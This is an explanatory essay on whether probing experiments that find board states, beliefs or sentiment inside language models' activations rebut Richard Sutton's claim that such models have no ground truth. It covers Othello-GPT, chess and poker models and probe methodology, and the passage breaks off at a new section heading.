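# Do internal world representations answer the charge that language models have no ground truth?

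## What does it mean to say that language models have no ground truth?

The no-ground-truth critique is the claim that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to imitate speakers and have nothing in the world to check their predictions against. Ground truth here means the fact or outcome that shows whether a prediction or action was right. For a weather forecast, it is the next day's weather. The critique's best-known advocate is Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

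Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense. According to Quanta Magazine, the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah are among those who find it obvious that language models contain a small-scale model of external reality. People who share their view often cite experiments in which researchers read board positions, places, dates or the truth of a statement out of a model's internal activity. Whether such experiments answer Sutton depends on which of his several claims is meant.

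### How developers build a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model a huge body of mostly human text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

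Suppose a document says "A goldfish has a memory of three seconds", a popular error. A model that gave "three" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22, using natural logarithms. A model that gave it 0.1, perhaps because other documents report experiments on goldfish, has a loss of about 2.30. The calculation does not use how long goldfish actually remember things. That fact may affect the loss indirectly, since a model will predict the whole body of text better if it can distinguish writers who repeat the error from writers who know better. Even then, training scores the model on how well it predicts what each writer wrote.

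Pretraining produces a system that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it further on example conversations and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Developers also train many recent models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. They normally freeze the weights after that. What a user types can still change the output, because the model's output depends on the preceding text, but it doesn't change the weights.

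As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which vary with the input. A probe is a simple function that researchers train to read from those activations a chosen property, such as the position of a piece on a board.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton made the most quoted version of the critique in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He rejected the common view, which Patel raised, that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text requires building a model of the world. "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people," he said. He argued that a world model would let a system predict what will happen, while language models can only "predict what a person would say". On this account, a language model is a speaker model, a model of what somebody would say or write, whether or not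 it is true.

Patel objected that a language model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton accepted that it would answer the question properly, but he denied that the answer was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing in the model changes if the user then says something quite different. This is why he says that language models are not surprised. By surprise he means the adjustment a learner makes when the outcome differs from its prediction, not a feeling. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction was exactly that, a guess followed by an update. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, and "not what the world will give them in response to what they do."

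Sutton and Patel seem to be talking about different stages. During pretraining, the next token comes from a finished document. The model predicts it, the loss measures the error and the weights are corrected, much as Patel says. During use, the model produces the next token itself. This is closer to an action, and its consequences (the user's answer, or the error message from a program) arrive after the weights have stopped changing. Taken literally, Sutton's remark that "there's no ground truth" is too strong for pretraining, because the document does establish which token came next, although it establishes only what somebody wrote.

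Sutton also argued in the interview that a language model has no goal, and therefore "there's no right thing to say." He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in treating intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Patel proposed next-token prediction as the language model's goal, but Sutton rejected this because predicting tokens does not influence them. He also concluded that pretraining cannot supply useful prior knowledge for later learning, because a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and the set-up contains no truth for it to be about. Many people who build these systems would dispute that conclusion. Sutton did allow that a system working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said mathematics involves carrying out the consequences of assumptions,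 whereas "the empirical world has to be learned."

Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, has made a related complaint without Sutton's emphasis on action. In Robert Wiblin's summary, Bengio wants to stop training systems to predict what a human would say next and instead train them to assign probabilities to claims based on how likely they are to be true. A system could do this without ever acting in the world, which would not satisfy Sutton.

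### Three claims that need separate tests

Sutton runs his points together in conversation. Stated apart, they are:

- (a) A language model models speakers, and not the world they speak about.
- (b) Nothing checks a language model's predictions against what follows an action.
- (c) A language model has no goal, so no output is the right one.

A system can have some of these without the others. A network that learned only from the automatic logs of a weather station would model the weather rather than a speaker, but it would never act, so its predictions would never be checked against the results of its actions. A robot that moved its arm at random and learned to predict where the arm ended up would constantly have its predictions checked without having a goal. Sutton's own design for an intelligent agent allows for this kind of learning. The agent's transition model predicts the results of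 its actions and is learned from everything the agent observes, of which reward is only a small part.

Of the three claims, probes bear directly only on (a). If a researcher can read the state of a game board from a model's activations and show that the model relies on it, then the model contains information about the board as well as about the people who write down moves. That would count against (a). It would not show whether anyone ever compared the model's predictions with the results of its actions, because that depends on how the model was trained and used. It also would not establish what makes one output right and another wrong.

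Sutton distinguishes an agent's transition model from its perception component, which constructs "your sense of where you are now". A successful probe for a board position would have found something like the perception component. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Hu Hanyan's (胡含嫣, 2026) report on a speech Sutton gave in July 2026, he considers it an abuse of the word to call a mere neural network a "model". He reserves the term for the transition model, which an agent should be able to use to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Somebody who replies to him with a map of cities recovered from a network's activations is therefore using "world model" in a different sense from his.

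One difficulty with claim (a) is that modelling speakers can't be cleanly separated from modelling the world. People often know what they are talking about, so what they write varies with the facts. A system that has to predict a chess commentator's next sentence will do better if it keeps track of the board. Sutskever gives the boldest version of this argument in a remark quoted in the blog post *Sutton's View* (2025): "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality." The argument gives a reason to expect representations of the world inside a model that predicts speakers well. It cannot show that training produces them, since a network might reach the same predictions by a simpler method, so experiments are needed to find out.

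### Patel's and Mowshowitz's replies

Patel returned to the subject in his October 2025 essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He concedes that the target of pretraining is what a human was likely to say, and that this is not ground truth in Sutton's sense. He asks whether developers specifically train language models to model how their actions will affect the world, and answers, "No, they are not." This comes close to accepting claim (b) outright, at least as a description of training.

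Patel disputes claim (a). He writes that language models clearly develop a deep representation of the world, because their training rewards them for having one, and he points to how flexibly and coherently they teach him biology and history. Sutskever makes the same argument about training. The evidence from teaching is weaker than Patel suggests, because a very good speaker model that represented only how biologists write would presumably also teach biology well, at least for a while. To tell the two possibilities apart, one has to look inside the model or find questions on which they predict different answers.

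Patel's other argument is that if these representations do not qualify as a world model, then the term is being defined by the process people think is necessary to build one, not by the capabilities the concept implies. This seems right, because if "world model" simply meant "model learned by acting in the world", claim (a) would be true of pretrained language models by definition and no experiment could refute it. But in the interview Sutton also offered a test of capability, which is whether the system can predict what would happen. Patel's objection does not rule out that test, and a language model might pass or fail it regardless of how it was built.

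Patel also doubts that the label matters much. He cares whether a model of humans helps a system start learning from ground truth, and he thinks it plainly does. His evidence is that developers applied reinforcement learning to pretrained models and obtained gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which nobody knew how to reach from scratch. This is his reply to Sutton's remark about priors, and it also bears on claims (b) and (c), since reinforcement learning supplies outcomes and rewards. Going by Patel's own summary of his position, Sutton could respond that people provide the environments and choose the skills, so the system still learns little from engagement it directs itself.

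In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that an architecture built around continual learning from real interaction might be a better approach to AI, but he objects to Sutton's description of existing systems. He calls it "a form of essentialism", in which critics declare that language models can never do one thing because they lack another, and keep saying so when someone shows them a model doing the first and often the second as well. This objection is strong against flat denials of ability. "They don't have the ability to predict what will happen" is an empirical claim, and critics should abandon it if models turn out to predict what will happen. The objection is weaker against claim (b) read as an account of where the training signal comes from. A model could predict the results of actions quite well after learning about them only from other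 people's reports, and (b) would still describe its pretraining correctly.

### The 2026 restatement

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He co-founded the new firm, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The two set out their position in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, in which Sutton spoke more warmly about language models than he had with Patel. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough in the skilful use of language, and said that skill was "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

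In the interview, Sutton also made a more careful version of the point about ground truth. He said that any system that holds knowledge needs something to keep that knowledge correct. For a large language model, people do this through a lot of further training after pretraining. They make sure that the result is correct, "and then they freeze it after that." In 2025 he had told Patel that "there isn't any truth" in the language-model framework. Here he accepts that there is a standard of correctness but says that people provide it, so his objection becomes that the model cannot check its knowledge itself. He said much the same at a conference in July 2026. *强化学习之父* (Jin Yezi 金叶子, 2026) reports that he listed two core limits of models that depend mainly on human data: they lack goals and rewards, and they have difficulty confirming facts on their own. This version is easier to defend, partly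 because it can be true even if a language model contains a great deal of accurate information.

Sutton and Javed think the arrangement must eventually fail because of the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains many other agents, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation. The agent has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it encounters, and people cannot do all of the adjusting in advance. Sutton and Javed dismiss synthetic data, which is training examples generated by a program, for the same reason. Somebody still has to decide which examples are good, and a simulation is far less complex than the thing it simulates.

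They therefore object less to pretraining than to what comes after it. Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the "big disagreement" is over letting the model stop learning once people use it. His interviewers pointed out that models do pick things up from the text in their context. He agreed that new context changes the model's state, but he does not count this as a substitute for changing the weights. He made an exception for updates like those at the coding company Cursor, which collects data from the many people who use its autocomplete model and updates the weights from it. Javed called this continual learning, but said it is inefficient because one user cannot teach the model something specific.

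On this view, the problem for the evidence from probes is whether a model's representations stay accurate, rather than whether they were accurate to begin with. Suppose a frozen model has an accurate internal map of the world's cities, and a government then moves its capital. A user can mention the move, and the model can take it into account for the rest of that conversation. But the weights that produced the map do not change until the developers train the model again.

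## What would a probe have to show to count as a rebuttal?

A model's internal map can go out of date only if the model has one. Researchers usually look for such a map with a probe, and how much they can conclude depends on the details of the method.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) uses a story about false belief as an illustration. Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is out. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents where the chocolate is. She writes several thousand similar stories, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer once the model has processed the last word. She labels each story's activations, which are a long list of numbers, with the world state, "blue" or "green". She then uses most of the stories to fit a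 function that predicts the label from the numbers, and tests it on the rest. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "green" if the total is above a threshold. Some researchers use a small neural network instead, because the model might store the property in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

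If the probe does well on the held-out stories, the location can be decoded from the activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of, say, 87.8 is high or low. The score depends on the probe and the stories as well as on the language model, and it means little without something to compare it with.

### Why a high score can mislead

One danger is that the probe learns the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so ELMo cannot have learned them. A probe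 can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

Their linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones. Its selectivity was therefore 4.5 points, against 26.0 for the linear probe, which makes its high score weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the probe with one hidden layer scored higher on the nonsense version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang reduced the problem by shrinking the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and hardly changed its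 accuracy on the real ones.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to using control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it a single tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task no longer resembles natural language. Despite this objection, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for reading probe accuracy. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, a limitation that matters more for world states. A researcher could build a control task for the longitudes of cities by shuffling the longitudes among the names. But the location of Maxi's chocolate doesn't belong to any one word, so a probe for it needs a different control.

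One option is to run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistics of the time picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper's demonstration uses BERT, another early language model, with random weights. A simple probe of its activations for 300 film-review sentences could predict with some success whether a sentence was positive or negative. This is possible because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still find traces of words such as "awful".

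Other baselines give the probe the words themselves, for example as static word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector computed from the words it occurs with. The test stories can also contain shortcuts. In most Maxi stories the chocolate ends up in the cupboard named last, so a probe that picked up the last colour word would seem to have found a representation of the room. The researcher needs some stories in which the last colour word gives the wrong answer.

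Even a well-controlled probe does not establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers usually change the activations so that the probe's answer switches, for example from "green" to "blue", and check whether the model now continues the story as if the chocolate were in the blue cupboard. Such tests have had mixed results. In Belinkov's account, one team used a probe to adjust a model's activations and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. Another team removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations and found that a high probe score did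 not necessarily mean a large drop in the model's performance.

Interventions can also mislead. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if there is no limit on the functions that translate activations into the algorithm's variables. Their experiments produced nearly perfect matches even with randomly initialised networks. Interventions therefore need a simple translation, just as probes do. A failed intervention isn't conclusive either, because other pathways in a network can compensate for a removed component, as they did in cases that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites.

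### A definition of "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn requirements of this sort into a definition, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a living room. A camera, which they call the observation function α, turns the room into an image, X. The robot's network turns the image into motor commands, Y. Cutting the network at a middle layer splits it into f₁, which computes activations Z from the image, and f₂, which computes the commands from Z. M is a simplified version of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan.

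There are two routes from the room to the floor plan. A function φ₁ goes there directly, as a person with a tape measure might. The longer route passes through the camera and the first part of the network, and then applies a probe, g, to the activations. The network contains the world model M if both routes give the same result:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

(The circles mean that the functions apply from right to left.) Researchers must choose both φ₁ and g from classes of simple functions that they specify in advance. Otherwise they could choose any g and define M as whatever came out. Good performance is not enough, because a program could predict the next board in noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table, and Li and colleagues see no use in calling that a model of the game. They also accept that the equation will hold only approximately in real networks, which may combine a world model with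 rules of thumb.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no comparably simple function could recover M straight from the input. This condition can be hard to meet because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of matters such as gender and the relation between countries and capitals, so a network that receives them may add very little. A world model is emergent only if no comparably simple function could recover M from the output. If developers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, finding sentiment inside it is unsurprising. A world model is causal if M determines some aspect of the network's output. Li and colleagues would like M to determine the whole output, but they doubt that anyone will find so complete a model inside ChatGPT.

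The definition covers only states. Li and colleagues say it is enough for a network to represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would reserve the term "world model" for systems that represent a state, model how it changes (including, where relevant, under intervention) and generate testable predictions. Sutton would find this definition much closer to what he means by the term.

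For a language model, X is text, and the observation function is everything that happens between an event and someone writing about it. A person takes the place of the camera, and that person may be mistaken, joking or lying. The definition lets researchers choose whether M should describe the event or the person, and that choice is crucial to this dispute.

### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues' main language example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on over 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. They found that the activation of one of its 4,096 units separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A threshold on that single unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to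 92.88%. They then fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network produced praise ("Best hammock ever!") at the positive setting and complaints, with an occasional kind sentence, at the negative setting.

Sentiment was not part of the network's target output, and changing the unit changed the text, so the case looks emergent and causal. (Li and colleagues mention one paper that questions the unit's role in prediction, but they consider its results unclear.) Whether the network learned the property is more debatable. Reading one unit can show whether a reviewer is happy, which reading one character cannot. But an older classifier trained on labelled reviews, using only words and short phrases, scored 91.87% on the same test. The answer therefore depends on how much processing the baseline is allowed to do.

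The larger difficulty is that the unit represents a writer's state of mind. Li and colleagues take W to be the world in which people wrote the reviews, including the writers and their emotions, and M to be the writer's sentiment. This satisfies their definition, but Sutton could accept the experiment's results and cite them all as support for his view, since a system that predicts what a person would say ought to represent how that person feels.

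If a delighted buyer and a buyer furious about the colour both reviewed the same kettle, the unit would presumably take opposite values, although the kettle boils water equally well in both cases. The unit might not follow the writer's real feelings either. Here φ₁ is a human labeller's judgement of the review, and a labeller would call a paid reviewer's praise positive whatever the reviewer privately thought of the kettle. To count against the claim that language models only model speakers, a probe has to recover something about the kettle.

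### Six conditions

The points so far suggest six conditions that a state representation might meet, roughly in order of how much trouble they would cause for the no-ground-truth critique:

1. The state is decodable. A simple probe recovers the world state from activations on examples it was not fitted to.
2. The probe beats a surface baseline. It does clearly better than a comparable probe that has only word statistics to work with.
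3. The model uses the representation. Changing it changes the output as the new state would predict.
4. The representation is coherent and carries over. The decoded states fit together into one consistent model, which also works on new tasks.
5. The representation follows the world where world and speakers disagree. It matches the facts even when what most people say is false.
6. The representation supports predictions about the results of actions.

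Decodability alone doesn't rebut any of Sutton's three claims. The state could be decodable even from a network that passed its input along unchanged, if the input already contained the state in a simple form. Beating a surface baseline is evidence against a different criticism, that language models only mimic superficial patterns in their training data. Sutton's claims don't depend on that criticism, because a model of speakers can be very sophisticated.

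Claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world, is less plausible if the model uses a representation of something other than a speaker. For example, when researchers edit the internal board of a network trained on Othello moves, its predicted moves change to match. The evidence against the claim is stronger if the representation is also coherent, because a model could use a set of unrelated shortcuts that do not amount to a model of anything. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly distinguish a weak sense of "world model", which requires only that the state be decodable, from a strong sense, which also requires the model to be coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation to new situations. They conclude that the evidence for language models mostly supports the weak sense, with exceptions where the training data cover a domain densely.

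The most direct test of claim (a) is a case where speakers are wrong, because a perfect speaker model and a perfect world model agree whenever speakers are right. Maxi wrongly believes his chocolate is in the blue cupboard, and a model that tracked only what he would say would place it there. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Zhu and co-workers tested two fairly small models on false-belief stories. Linear probes could separately decode the character's belief and the actual state of affairs, and steering the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance on such tasks. This is good evidence that a language model can distinguish one person's belief from the facts of a story.

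But the narrator supplies those facts. The chocolate's location is a text-implied state, one that a reader can work out from the text. The popular error about goldfish memory is a harder case, because the writer is wrong about a real animal and nobody in the document corrects him. A researcher would have to take her labels from experiments on goldfish and find that the model's internal state agrees with them even where the model predicts that the writer will repeat the error.

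Predicting the results of actions also bears on claim (a), because it is Sutton's own test for a world model. Researchers can test this ability without decoding a model's internal states, by asking for predictions and comparing them with what happens. The ability bears only indirectly on claim (b), that nothing checks a language model's predictions against what follows an action. In the interview with Patel, Sutton described an agent's knowledge as statements about its own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action. The agent can test these statements against the stream. A probe might find such a statement in a model's activations without showing that anything had ever tested it. Still, claim (b) would matter much less if the model predicted consequences well.

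None of the six conditions addresses claim (c), that a language model has no goal and so no output is the right one. The closest evidence in van Duijn and colleagues comes from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets. The model represented candidate rhyme words before it began the second line, and the line changed when researchers suppressed the planned word or substituted another. In a limited sense the model was aiming at something, but not at a change in the world, which Sutton requires of a goal.

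## What do models trained on board games show?

In a board game, the world state is the position on the board, which a short program can work out from the list of moves. Researchers who probe a network trained on a game therefore always know the true state, which they often don't with ordinary text. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which used the game Othello. The three people who wrote the definition of a world model given above were all on the team.

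### Othello-GPT

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Four discs, two of each colour, start in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap an unbroken line of the opponent's discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn, and when neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't show directly who owns a square.

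Li and colleagues trained separate copies of a small network, Othello-GPT, on two sets of Othello games. The championship set came from two online archives, with about 7,600 and 133,000 games between people who were presumably trying to win. For the synthetic set, a program generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was a sequence of up to 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Each copy of the network started with random weights and was trained only to predict the next token. The researchers didn't give it the rules, tell it which squares were neighbours or show it a board.

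After training on the synthetic games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions from new games. The figure was 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising whole games cannot explain this. Black has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games that left out one of them, its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%. These figures count only the top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network trained on synthetic games gives to illegal moves grows during a game to about 7% near the end.

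Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by fitting 64 probes to each layer, one for each square. Each probe classified its square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes on the synthetic network were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, with an error at the seventh layer of 1.7% on the synthetic network, compared with 26.2% on the untrained one. Their lowest error on the championship network was 9.4%.

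A classifier that doesn't compute flips is a harder baseline to beat than an untrained network, because many discs still have the colour they had when a player put them down. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained such a classifier. It was given who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, and it was right about 80% of the time. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network represents the flips. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues scored 98.3%, well above the baseline, and Garg's own nonlinear probe, fitted to fewer positions, reached 89%.

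Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the board. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, say from black to white. They did this at every layer from the fourth onwards, since later layers could otherwise recover the old colour from unchanged activations. The list of moves given to the network stayed the same. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network could not have met it in training. Errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

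### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) argue that the earlier linear probes failed because of their labels. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the synthetic network reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the labels were black, white and empty.

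This coding suits a network that has to predict both players' moves, because swapping the colour of every disc would turn black's legal moves into white's. A network that stored colours would need separate rules for black's and white's turns, but one that stores "mine" and "yours" needs only the rule that a move is legal on an empty square from which a line of your discs ends in one of mine. Nanda and colleagues also found that some parts of the network gather information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's.

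The same coding explains the failure of the linear probes. Suppose that one direction in the activations has a high value when the disc on D3 belongs to the player about to move. A high value then means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't reverse its interpretation of that value at every move, but a probe with a hidden layer can, by combining the value with whose turn it is. So a probe may fail only because the researcher defined the property in a form that the network does not use.

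Linear probes also made the intervention much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which should erase a disc, reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Because the edit uses a single direction for each state of each square, it also avoids the overly flexible translations that Sutter and colleagues warned about. The probe also passes Garg's test easily, closing 92% of the gap between his baseline and a perfect score.

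However, the network does not seem to work out the whole board before every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found cases where the correct set of legal moves appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and these became more common from about the middle of the game. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. The network still used the board in these late positions, since editing it reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

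### A chess model that also represents the player

Othello-GPT's best results came from random games, and Nanda's methods had worked poorly on the championship version. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship set was too small. He trained two networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The input was each game in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64%, counting draws as half, against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated roughly 1,300.

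Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of 12 pieces, six kinds for each player. They were right for 99.6% of squares in the larger network and 74.7% in an untrained one. He then found a piece that the network was about to move and removed it from the internal board by subtracting the matching probe direction. He sampled further moves and checked whether they would be legal if the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%, but it also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

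Games also carry information about the people who played them. Karvonen fitted a probe to tell players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Leaving out everyone in between makes the task easier than rating a typical player. He then computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations over 2,000 games between weak players from the average over 2,000 games between strong ones.

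Adding this vector hardly helped in ordinary games against Stockfish, where the network's win rate rose from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting a skill vector cut the win rate to 11.9%. Adding the vector helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the play of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as played by weak players.

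This network models both the board and the player. The board determines which moves are possible, and the player's skill affects which of them he is likely to choose, so a good prediction needs both. Sutton contrasts predicting what a person would say with having a model of the world, but here predicting what a person does depends on modeling the world that person is looking at. Claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world they speak about, is therefore wrong about this network if taken literally.

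The skill experiment also gives some support to claim (c), that a language model has no goal. In the games with random openings, the network could play much better than it did. It played badly because training had rewarded it for predicting the likely move, and after 20 random moves the likely move is a poor one. A player who wanted to win would not start playing worse because the position was odd.

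Later work on chess is less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and tested them against programs that chose legal moves likely to provoke mistakes. Every model could be made to play illegal moves, and in most of them the board found by the probes had no causal role in the predictions. The conflict with Karvonen's results may arise partly because Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer. When Karvonen edited only the last layer of his smaller network, 42.5% of the moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% without any edit. Editing only the fifth of its eight layers raised this to 85.5%.

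All these networks were trained only on game records, but there is also some evidence from general-purpose language models. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) describes probes that recovered features of chess positions from Qwen and Mistral models that had no extra training on chess. The probes were considerably less accurate for Mistral, though still much better than chance.

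### Seven language models play Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They tested each model with and without earlier training on language. On the full synthetic dataset, every version's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the task was to predict two moves in a row, error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%. Earlier training on language often made the results worse. On the full championship dataset, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 13.6% with language training and 5.6% without.

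So the ability to learn legal play does not depend on one particular network. Yuan and Søgaard also claim much stronger evidence that the models learn the board itself, which is harder to accept. They looked for a mapping that would align one model's activations with another's, rather than fitting probes to the true positions. After alignment, similarity reached 97.2% in the reported results (the abstract gives 99%). But two models can resemble each other without either representing the board correctly. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and those trained on synthetic games still made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time. Bart and Mistral, the most similar pair, were wrong about a third of the time.

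### Poker and hidden cards

In Othello and chess, the moves reveal the whole position. Poker players have to act without seeing one another's cards, and a network that reads a partial record of a hand is in a similar situation. The best it can do is spread its bets over the possible hidden states. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, express this with a standard formula. If h is the record so far and z is a possible hidden state, then

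p(next token | h) = Σ p(next token | z, h) × p(z | h),

where the sum runs over all possible z. The term p(z | h) is called the belief state. In Othello it puts a probability of 1 on a single board.

Suppose a player raises 80% of the time with a strong hand and 30% of the time with a weak one, and both hands are equally likely at first. The chance of a raise is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If she raises, the probability that her hand is strong goes up to 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73, and the chance that she will raise again becomes about 0.66. A network that predicts her bets as well as possible has to keep something equivalent to that 0.73, although the number appears nowhere in the record. Kamel and colleagues prove that, with the players' strategies fixed, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the belief state's probabilities, which is a reason to look for beliefs with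 linear probes.

Their experiment only partly tests the idea. They trained a GPT-2-type network on more than two million simulated hands of Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and everyone shares the cards on the table. A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 98% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a linear probe. Another nonlinear probe estimated a player's chance of winning. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those from simulations, which corresponds to about a third of the variance.

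Neither result shows clearly that the network holds beliefs about hidden cards. The rank of a hand is determined by cards in the input, so a nonlinear probe might compute it from them. The chance of winning also depends heavily on the player's own cards, which the researchers left visible while hiding everyone else's. Both properties were easiest to read in the earliest layers, as one would expect if the probes were relying on the input. Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network and no interventions. A more direct test would be to check whether the network's internal probability of a strong hand increases when an opponent raises, and whether editing that probability changes the predicted bets.

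### How game records differ from ordinary text

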